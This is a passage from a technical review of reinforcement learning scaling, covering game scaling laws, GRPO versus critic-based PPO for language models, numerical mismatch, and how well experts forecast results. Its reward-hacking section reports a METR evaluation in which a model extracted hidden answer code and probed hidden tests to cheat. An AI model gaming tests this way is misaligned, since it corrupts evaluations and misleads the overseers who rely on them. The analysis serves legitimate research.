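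The relation fits past results well but is limited as a forecasting tool. Intrinsic performance is defined by the compute that past runs needed, so it can't be used to predict how far a larger budget will raise the score above the best already seen. Hilton and colleagues also took measurements at different points of the same runs instead of doing a separate run for each budget, so they advise against relying on the exact constants.

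### The effect of a longer horizon

Hilton and colleagues used the digit task to isolate one effect of delayed rewards. At each step, the learner sees a random digit and immediately receives a reward of 1 if it labels the digit correctly, so its action has no influence on later rewards. They made the learner credit each action with later rewards too, using a discount factor of γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), where h is the horizon length. Those later rewards only add noise, with a variance (h + 1/h − 2) / 4 times that of a single reward. This factor is 0 for h = 1, about 2 for h = 10 and 24.5 for h = 100.

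The learner can average out this noise with more data. Theory therefore predicts that the number of interactions needed to reach a given accuracy is close to a + bh, where h is the horizon and a is the number needed with no delay. Under this formula, doubling the horizon at most doubles the data needed. The results for horizons from 1 to 256 followed this pattern closely, except at short horizons, especially with larger networks.

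In Du and colleagues' tree, by contrast, each extra step doubled the data needed. The two results are compatible because the digit task needs no exploration. Every guess gets an immediate reward, so the learner only has to work out which action earned it. A forecaster who assumes that data needs grow in proportion to the horizon therefore also assumes that the system can already find some reward.

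### Trading updates for data

Hilton and colleagues used methods that learn mainly from fresh data. Methods that store experience can also make more updates per step, which Fu, Kumar and colleagues had found to hurt performance beyond a certain point. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) nevertheless reports that the data and compute needed to reach a target return vary predictably with the number of updates per step. More updates reduce the data needed but increase the compute.

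To see how an engineer would use such a relation, suppose a learner that makes σ updates per step needs (1 + 1/σ) million steps. It then makes (σ + 1) million updates in total.

| Updates per step | Steps (millions) | Updates (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 11 |

With enough compute for 5 million updates, the best choice is 4 updates per step. An engineer with a robot might run 11 million updates to save 150,000 steps, while one with a fast simulator would prefer 1 update per step.

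*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) adds network size to this calculation. The best combination of size and update ratio follows a power law in the budget, and increasing only one of them took substantially more data than increasing both. Off-policy methods can therefore scale predictably despite their instability, at least within the range of settings where training works.

### Predictions tested at larger scale in 2026

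*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) tested its curves on runs with 10 and 100 times more compute, whereas earlier studies mostly fitted curves to existing results. The experiments used A2C, a simple actor-critic method from 2016, on StarPilot and on Craftax, a procedurally generated survival game.

To avoid the irregularities of game scores, they rated systems with Elo, the system used for chess players. Two systems each play the same 1,024 levels, and on each level the one with the higher score wins. In Elo, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For StarPilot, the relation they fitted to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) was:

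Elo = 240.97 × log₁₀(compute) − 3,186

Every tenfold increase in compute should therefore add about 241 points, enough for the larger system to win 80% of comparisons with the smaller one. For 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the formula gives 240.97 × 19 − 3,186, or about 1,392 points.

| | Predicted Elo | Achieved Elo |
|---|---|---|
| StarPilot, 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 |
| StarPilot, 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 |
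| Craftax, 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 |
| Craftax, 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 |

At 100 times the compute, both predictions were about 80 rating points too high, so a system as good as predicted would beat the real one 61% of the time. That is a small error for such a long extrapolation, and similar curves fitted to the average score were much less accurate. In Craftax, however, the last tenfold increase in compute raised the rating by only about 100 points, less than half of what the formula implies. Part of the shortfall may be due to noise or to using only one network size in the final run, but gains could also be starting to slow.

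The final Craftax system scored 54.0%, compared with a previous published best of 20.6%. It used 135 billion frames of experience, while the earlier system used 4 billion, so the record is evidence that scale improves performance rather than that the method is more efficient.

Craftax also produced an exception to smooth scaling. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and won again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suspect this happened because the learner first earns rewards by fighting, then discovers that entering a dungeon earns more and stops fighting. On their account, it doesn't need a larger network while it replaces one skill with another, so the smaller network does better because it gets more experience for the same compute. They left the lowest budget out of the Craftax fits for this reason, and they doubt that a single law applies to all RL tasks.

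In 2026, *TQL* also made progress with large value networks. It uses transformers, the architecture behind language models, to estimate values, and traces their poor scaling to *attention collapse*, in which the network comes to weight a few parts of its input heavily and largely ignores the rest. Preventing this made performance improve with network size, while earlier methods got worse as networks grew. The experiments used continuous control tasks in which the learner had only a fixed set of past data.

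### Whether the gains need retuning

Each of these scaling results involved adjusting at least one other setting as the network grew. Hilton and colleagues call Adam's step size by far the most important hyperparameter in their experiments. For the generated games and the digit task, they tuned it for one network size and then made it inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so a network four times as wide gets half the step size. For Dota 2, they tuned it separately for each size and arrived at roughly the same rule. Henderson and colleagues had made no such adjustment when their larger PPO network failed.

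Instead of tuning repeatedly, Zheng and colleagues used formulas to predict the best training settings for a given amount of compute. In StarPilot, the best batch size (the number of observations per update) grew about fifteenfold as compute grew a thousandfold, while the best step size hardly changed. They fitted the formulas to smaller runs and tested them against a full search at 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The predicted settings scored 32.0 in StarPilot and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best settings found. Engineers can apparently scale up on these tasks without a new search at each size.

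The small-scale search still takes a lot of compute, however. Zheng and colleagues tried 196 combinations of batch size, step size and network size at each of seven budgets. With five seeds per combination, the search at 10¹⁷ FLOPs used about as much compute as ten final runs at 10¹⁹. Stopping at 10¹⁶ would have reduced the compute for the whole search to that of about one and a half final runs.

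The formulas also differ between tasks. At 10¹⁵ FLOPs, they give a recommended batch size of about 500 observations for StarPilot and 2,200 for Craftax. A developer would have to repeat the small experiments for each new kind of task before relying on the curve, and couldn't fit a curve at all if the small runs never found a reward.

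## Reinforcement learning on large language models

A pretrained language model already solves some problems before RL begins, so developers can use RL to make it succeed more often on tasks whose answers a program can check. This has worked much better than one would expect from the counterexamples of the 1990s alone, even though the networks are enormous and the only feedback is often a single number at the end of a long answer. It has worked mainly because developers removed the parts of RL that had caused the most trouble.

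### One training step

In this kind of training, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For a programming task, it runs tests on the code.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular method called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the rule for rewards of 0 and 1:

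advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, so training raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, including any good steps.

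| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This is common when a task is too hard or too easy. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, all eight answers will be wrong in 92% of groups. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found that dropping such groups from the batch improved the results of long training runs. Permanently removing prompts that the model already got right at least 90% of the time also helped.

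GRPO uses PPO's clipping. With the usual limit of 20%, raising a token's probability from 10% to 12% can increase the training objective, but raising it further doesn't increase the objective any more. Many versions, including the one in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), also penalise the model for moving away from a fixed reference model.

### What remains of the deadly triad

GRPO still depends on function approximation, with networks of billions of parameters. But it doesn't bootstrap, because it has no value estimates. Its baseline is the average reward of finished answers, which lies between 0 and 1 and so can't diverge as DQN's estimates can. Learning is also close to on-policy. The answers may come from a version of the model that is a few updates old, whereas DQN learns from up to a million stored frames.

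Reinforcement learning on language models has mostly avoided the instability of bootstrapping rather than solved it, so GRPO's success doesn't show that bootstrapping has become safe with large networks. Bootstrapping is also easier to avoid with language than in most other settings, because a developer can give the model the same prompt sixteen times and compare the results. A robot can't easily return to exactly the same situation that many times, and a customer won't repeat the same interaction that often.

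This doesn't explain why such a crude signal is enough. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) points out that PPO and even REINFORCE also work unexpectedly well on language models, so GRPO's baseline can't be the whole explanation. It adds that a group average is generally a poor substitute for a critic in standard RL tasks. The pretrained model is probably a large part of the explanation, as the theory of coverage suggests.

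Some theory also supports the group average itself. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, proved that with enough samples GRPO does as well as a policy-gradient method with an exact value function. The average is less accurate when the sample is small. For example, if the model's true success rate on a prompt is 25%, the mean of eight answers has a standard error of 15 percentage points.

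### Why critics did badly

A good critic could identify the step where an answer went right or wrong, which a group average can't do. But a critic also takes a lot of memory and compute, since it is typically as large as the model being trained.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how well PPO's critic estimates the value of a partly written answer. They trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. To estimate the correct value of a partly written answer, they had the model finish it 256 times and counted how often it got the right result. They then gave the 7-billion-parameter model's critic five possible next steps. For most of the training run, it rated the best step highest little more often than the one in five expected by chance.

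This critic was well trained by the usual measure, *explained variance*, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that a critic's estimates account for. Its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can probably score that high by telling easy problems from hard ones, without being able to tell a good step from a bad one in the same answer. By contrast, TD-Gammon's values were inaccurate but ranked the available moves well, which is what matters for choosing what to reinforce.

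Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with more sampling. At each step of an answer, their method has the model write nine continuations and uses the share that succeed as the value. If six of the nine continuations started before a step succeed, and three of the nine started after it do, the step's advantage is 3/9 − 6/9 = −0.33. The extra sampling made each update up to five times slower for the small model and twice as slow for the large one. But the method reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of PPO's total time for the small model and two-thirds for the large one.

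Longer answers need more computation, and an answer with 100 steps needs 900 continuations. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) adds that a model restarted from its own partial text can behave slightly differently from one that continues uninterrupted. The estimates are then unbiased only for the restarted process.

### Making critics useful again

*VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, traces much of the critic's failure on long answers to bootstrapping. Developers often set λ, which controls how much a method relies on actual rewards, to 0.95. The final reward then has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, at 100 tokens from the end of an answer. Answers can be thousands of tokens long, so for most of such an answer the critic learns almost entirely from its own estimates. Those estimates start out biased because developers usually initialise the critic from a model trained to score only complete answers.

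The ByteDance researchers made seven changes to PPO and trained a model with 32 billion parameters. They then removed the changes one at a time. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts.

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| GRPO, as reported by DeepSeek | 47 |
| DAPO, a later variant of GRPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without pretraining the critic | 11 |
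| VAPO without separate settings of λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without adjusting λ to the answer's length | 45 |
| VAPO without a higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| VAPO without any one of the other three changes | 53–55 |

The two changes with the largest effects both train the critic on actual rewards. Before RL begins, pretraining fits the critic to the rewards of finished answers from a fixed policy. Using separate λ values for the critic and the policy lets the critic use λ = 1, which removes bootstrapping from its targets. The policy still uses some bootstrapping, but less as answers get longer, and its λ is 0.998 for an answer of 10,000 tokens.

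VAPO's lead over DAPO is equivalent to only three problems on a 30-problem test, although its best scores were between 60 and 61 in all three training runs. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the critic, because VAPO includes a term that directly imitates correct answers. Without that term, it scored 54.

Critics have a smaller advantage in other comparisons. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports three runs each of GRPO and VC-PPO, the critic-based method from which VAPO took its two most important changes. GRPO averaged 50.0 across six mathematics benchmarks, and VC-PPO averaged 50.9. Variation between runs would not easily explain the difference, but it is a small improvement given that VC-PPO requires training a second large network.

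### When a critic is worth having

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) suggests why these results differ. It compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and found that which method works better depends largely on batch size, the number of answers used for each update.

Each method estimates the direction in which to change the policy. A critic makes this estimate less noisy, but if its values are wrong, the estimate also points in a slightly wrong direction on average. A larger batch averages out noise but does nothing about a wrong average. Wei and colleagues approximate the expected accuracy of an update's direction as:

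accuracy ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here B is the batch size, ν (nu) is the amount of noise, and c is the accuracy the method would reach with unlimited data, where 1 means a perfect direction. Suppose a method with a critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and a method without one has c = 1 and ν = 1,000.

| Batch size | With a critic | Without a critic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
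| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, PPO mostly did better than GRPO with smaller batches but lost its advantage with larger ones. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On longer tasks, in which a model works in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the two methods tied at 2,048. The terminal results come from only one training run per setting. PPO's critic was also given information such as the reference solution, so an ordinary critic might do worse.

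In simulated control tasks, bootstrapping itself contributed little. PPO that used the critic only as a baseline, with no bootstrapping, scored within 0.004 of lightly bootstrapped PPO (on a scale from 0 to 1) at every batch size. GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO more often than it overtook the other versions. This supports the view that language-model training works partly because it does not use bootstrapping, and that critics help most when developers limit bootstrapping.

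Critics may matter more as tasks get longer. In HalfCheetah, the noise in GRPO's updates was 28 times greater with episodes of 200 steps than with episodes of 5. At 200 steps, lightly bootstrapped PPO still outperformed GRPO at the largest batch tested, 65,536. On terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time, but at the largest batch, GRPO needed 18–29% less computing time for the same result. If each attempt at a task takes hours, developers will have a stronger reason to use critics again, which would bring back some of the problems that GRPO avoids.

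### Off-policy data from the software

Developers generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Both load the same weights, but they order and round the arithmetic differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, answers that look on-policy are therefore off-policy for the program that trains on them. A 0.01% difference in each token's probability, if always in the same direction, compounds to a factor of 2.7 in the probability of a 10,000-token answer.

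*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a system in which the training and inference programs agree exactly, so the effect of a mismatch can be studied separately from other causes of instability. Small numerical disagreements between the two programs were enough on their own to make training collapse.

One correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the trainer's probability for that token divided by the generator's. If the generator gave a token a probability of 10% and the trainer gives it 12%, the weight is 1.2. A few rare tokens can get very large weights, so *QaRL* (2026) describes versions that cap the weight or discard answers where it is too large. Correcting token by token is also incomplete, because it ignores how likely the trainer was to produce the preceding text.

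Researchers can also reduce the disagreement at its source. Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic for the model's last layer in both programs, which raised the projected plateau in success rate from 52% to 61%. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several other remedies, including making the two programs agree bit for bit. Using the FP16 number format instead of BF16 also helps, because FP16 rounds about eight times more finely.

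Mixture-of-experts models have an additional problem because they send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. When two experts have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can make the generator use one and the trainer the other, so that they perform different calculations on the same token. To avoid this, developers can record which experts the generator used and use the same ones during training.

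Researchers disagree about whether the mismatch is mainly a numerical problem. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that it grows as training becomes unstable, and proposes reducing the step size when answers suddenly get longer, which it describes as a reliable early warning. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the mismatch into a numerical part that stays roughly constant and a part that grows because the generator is running an outdated policy. Its experiments used only small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

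The paper's remedy includes updating the generator when the *effective sample size* falls below half. This measures how many equally weighted answers would be as informative as the actual, unequally weighted ones:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If seven answers have a weight of 1 and an eighth has a weight of 8, the effective sample size is 15² / 71, or about 3.2. The eighth answer dominates the update, so the eight together count for about as much as three equally weighted answers.

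### Stale answers, lost variety and long answers

Some staleness is deliberate, because hardware would otherwise sit idle while the generator and the trainer waited for each other. Khatri and colleagues let the trainer get up to eight updates ahead of the generator and found this no worse than four. How they organised the work mattered more. Training was much more efficient when they sent each new version of the model to the generator immediately, even in the middle of an answer, than when they alternated between generating a large batch and training on it.

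A model can also lose variety as training reinforces successful answers. It gives more of its probability to a few ways of writing, and the answers in a group become alike. Standard clipping can make this worse. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one round, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Raising the upper limit to 28% gives rare tokens more room, and this accounted for 14 points of VAPO's score.

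However, variety alone is a poor guide to whether training is going well. Khatri and colleagues tracked *entropy*, which measures how spread out a model's probabilities are, and it fell in all their experiments. It fell in nearly the same way with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048, yet the larger batch produced much better results on other tests.

Overlong answers were a better warning sign. Developers set a maximum length, and an answer that reaches it is cut off. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with a batch size of 768, training typically became unstable when 10–15% of answers were cut off, and performance didn't recover without intervention. To address this, they interrupted long reasoning with a phrase that prompted the model to give its final answer. In their combined recipe on an 8-billion-parameter model, fewer than 5% of answers were cut off for most of training.

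### A scaling curve for language models

Khatri and colleagues also asked whether developers can predict the results of a long training run from its beginning. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour), mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 problems and regularly measured how often the model solved them. To these results they fitted an S-shaped curve:

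R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after compute C, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling the rate approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises (it is not the batch size B in the earlier formula). The table uses the fitted constants for two batch sizes.

| GPU-hours | Share of total gain, batch size 768 | Share of total gain, batch size 2,048 |
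|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 49% | 8% |
| 8,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 16,000 | 97% | 66% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 98% |
| Ceiling (A) | 61.0% | 64.5% |

A developer who compared the two batch sizes after 2,500 hours would probably choose the smaller one, which has the lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found several cases like this, where the method that did better in a short run did worse in a long one. They estimated from three repeated runs that the uncertainty in the ceiling is about 2 percentage points, so the 3.5-point difference between the two ceilings is probably real.

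Many recipes became unstable before their performance approached a ceiling. The starting recipe, which resembled GRPO, became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Raising the clipping limit extended training to about 5,000 hours, and using 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer extended it to about 6,000. Replacing clipping with a capped weight, so that every token still contributes to learning, extended it to about 7,000. A separate imitation of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after 6,000 hours. Another method, GSPO, sometimes diverged in the middle of training. Restarting from an earlier copy got training working again for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for a larger mixture-of-experts model.

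The final recipe, ScaleRL, combined the best choices and ran for 100,000 GPU-hours without collapsing, which is good evidence that it is stable. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest, but this is less impressive because there was little improvement left to predict. According to the curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run would therefore add at most 3 percentage points, not much more than the uncertainty in the curve's ceiling. Zheng and colleagues' test on games was much more demanding, since it extrapolated to 100 times more compute.

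The forecast still depended on the shape of the curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual form for pretraining, to data from the same 50,000 hours, it implied that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the actual success rate levelled off near 65%.

They then removed ScaleRL's components one at a time, training each version for 16,000 hours. The versions differed in efficiency, but their ceilings were within about 2 points of each other. The 32-bit repair had raised the ceiling by 9 points in the earlier recipe. With the other components present, it made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model, though it did help the larger one. How much a repair helps therefore depends on the rest of the recipe, as it did in the studies of PPO's implementation details.

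The main limitation for forecasters is that each curve applies to one model and one set of training problems. Allowing longer answers raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5%, and the mixture-of-experts model reached 71%, but forecasters couldn't have predicted either figure from the curve for the original set-up. The success rate was also measured on problems much like those used in training. In runs with smaller batches, it kept improving after scores on other benchmarks had stopped rising.

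### Whether RL adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only brings out ones it already had. One test is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A trained model that solves the same problem 60% of the time is far more useful, but its ability isn't entirely new.

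GRPO's design somewhat supports the view that RL brings out existing abilities. A prompt teaches the model nothing unless at least one answer in the group is right, so training begins with what the model can already do. If the best answers also become rarer during training, as in Huang and colleagues' construction, a trained model could be more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in a thousand attempts.

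The main contrary evidence comes from longer training. According to Khatri and colleagues, an earlier project, ProRL, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps and showed that prolonged RL can uncover solution strategies beyond the original model's capabilities. ProRL also periodically reset the policy and controlled the loss of variety in the model's outputs, so shorter or less careful training might not show the same effect.

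Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. The original model could sometimes do each step, but for practical purposes it couldn't do the task.

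Tests that allow many attempts also have a weakness when answers are easy to guess. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses at random has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Checking the reasoning as well as the final answer would make the comparison fairer. For forecasting economic effects, success on the first few attempts probably matters more than whether the model already had the ability before RL, but the latter matters for predicting how much RL can improve a given model.

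### Reward hacking

A checker can reward answers that don't do what the checker's designers intended. In the earlier GRPO example, suppose the two successful answers passed a programming task's tests by exploiting a bug in them, while the other six tried to solve the task and failed. The two exploits each get an advantage of +1.73, and the other answers each get −0.58. Training then makes the exploit more common, even though the optimisation is working correctly. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

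A similar problem can make a capable model hard to evaluate. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

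| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It believes, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. It also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

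METR didn't establish that RL caused this behaviour, and OpenAI's training may have differed from the methods described here. But a reliable training method could produce this kind of cheating from a faulty checker, just as the football program could learn to touch the ball reliably. Those exploits would appear as progress in scaling curves based on the same checker.

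## How well researchers have predicted results in machine learning

Careful experiments can take years to appear, and forecasters often need an answer sooner, so they ask specialists. People who have trained hundreds of RL systems presumably know things they haven't published. But DQN and the Dota 2 system both overturned beliefs that many RL researchers shared, so it matters how often such beliefs are right.

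### When a hunch deserves weight

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman started from opposite views of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments are often flawed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust if the environment contains regular patterns and the person has had a real chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, and they learned from later tests whether they had been right.

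A forecaster's confidence does not show that a forecast is accurate. As a young army psychologist, Daniel Kahneman was sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments barely predicted how candidates performed there, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

RL researchers only partly meet these conditions. Their field has regular patterns, such as the drop in soft divergence when each target contains more real rewards. Practice can also be fast, since a run in the experiments by Adkins and colleagues took about half a minute. But the feedback is often unclear, because averaging over five seeds can easily make the worse of two methods look better. Expertise in statistics doesn't automatically protect against this mistake. In a 1969 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, experienced statisticians, including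 two textbook authors, chose sample sizes poorly when they relied on intuition.

Quick feedback can mislead researchers. Anyone relying on short runs would have chosen the worse batch size in Khatri and colleagues' experiments and missed PPO's later collapse on the ant task. Researchers also get most of their practice on a few standard tasks, and the literature they read about other tasks leaves out many failures. Those who don't write down their predictions before a run can't know how often they were right.

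A researcher who predicted each week which of two versions would do better would have a meaningful record within a year. Someone guessing at random has a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right, but only about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 35 out of 50. A 40-year career, however, has room for only four consecutive ten-year forecasts. The result of next week's experiment also depends mostly on things the researcher can inspect, whereas progress over a decade depends on future budgets, hardware and other people's ideas. A good record of predicting experiments is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting a decade of progress.

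Van Hasselt and colleagues tested six hypotheses about DQN, which provides at least one small record of how well RL specialists predict results. Five held up, but these mostly followed from known theory. The one that failed concerned network size, the factor that matters most to forecasts based on compute.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to predict which of two competing methods had won on more benchmarks. They took the pairs of methods from conference papers and removed the results from the descriptions. The test for people covered 45 pairs from five topics in language processing. For each topic, five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged every pair, spending about nine minutes on each.

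The five researchers' majority vote was right for 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as random guessing. With only 45 pairs, the 95% interval runs from roughly 34% to 64%, so the researchers may have had some skill. Individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time. The researchers therefore seem to have shared some intuitions, but these didn't help them pick the winner. Some of them apparently favoured mathematically complex ideas that didn't work.

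Wen and colleagues also counted only the best researcher in each topic, which raised accuracy to 60.0%. They call this a ceiling for human performance, but it isn't evidence that these researchers were skilled, because Wen and colleagues chose them by their scores on the same pairs. If five people each guess at random on nine pairs, the best of them will get 69% right on average.

The study compared the researchers with a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a search tool for papers. The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%) and the researchers got 22, a difference that could still be luck. Its 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is a stronger result, and shows that the outcomes followed patterns a system could learn and were not pure noise. The 6,000 training pairs came with the right answers, which is far more scored feedback than a researcher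 normally gets.

Wen and colleagues say they can't rule out that some of those patterns may concern how people write papers rather than which methods work. On 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, accuracy was 63.6%. The task also differed from researchers' ordinary work, since they usually judge their own projects and can see the code and early results. None of the five topics was RL on games or robots, so the test provides little evidence about whether specialists can tell when a value function will diverge.

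### How predictable the results are

Three studies from 2026 tested language models on similar questions. They help show how predictable results in machine learning are, but they don't measure how well researchers predict them.

Training on past outcomes again improved predictions considerably. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. The trained model picked the better-performing idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which is much more capable in general but lacked this training.

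Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, gave five leading models a working program, its score and a proposed change to the code, and asked them to predict the new score rather than pick a winner. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of 269 changes, but its predictions shared only about half of their variation with the actual results. All five models also underestimated large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, the best model typically predicted a move of 1.2. If researchers make the same mistake, they will often be right about which changes help but underestimate the large improvements.

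RL seems harder to predict than other training. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs of language models and other systems. Forecasters saw the first 20% of each run and predicted the rest. The measure of skill was roughly:

skill = 1 − (forecast error / error from repeating the last value seen)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than assuming nothing will change scores 0. On the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model scored 0.66, and the best curve-fitting method, which had no information about the experiment, scored 0.62. On the reward curves of RL runs, the language model scored 0.43 and the curve-fitting method scored 0.13.

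Extrapolating the training curve predicts most of the result in pretraining but little of it in RL. On RL runs, about a third of the best model's lead over curve fitting came from reading the description and code. An experienced researcher would use the same sort of information, which is some reason to consult one. However, no method could reliably predict which runs would fail. Bu and colleagues had more success on simulated robots because they tracked the growth of the value estimates, whereas Zhao and colleagues' forecasters saw only one training metric.

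### Game and robot milestones in the 2016 survey

A 2016 survey is a fairer test of whether experts underestimate RL than a few famous successes are. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked 352 machine-learning researchers how many years it would take until each of 32 tasks had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to.

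In February 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored the median answers in a blog post that it describes as quick work. It used the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Each score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the milestone doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Rethink Priorities used the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey, to allow for the year that a laboratory would need to reach a milestone. It rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that the researchers had given, or up to 10% if the forecast was below that.

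Ten of the milestones concern games or robots, where RL is a natural method. The last column shows the date by which respondents to a 2022 repeat of the survey gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

| Milestone | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Probability scored | Met by February 2023 | 50% date in 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 90% | yes | 2027 |
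| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2, 4, 6 | 50% | no | 2024 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2, 5, 10 | 50% | no | 2025 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of training | 2, 5, 10 | 50% | no | 2027 |
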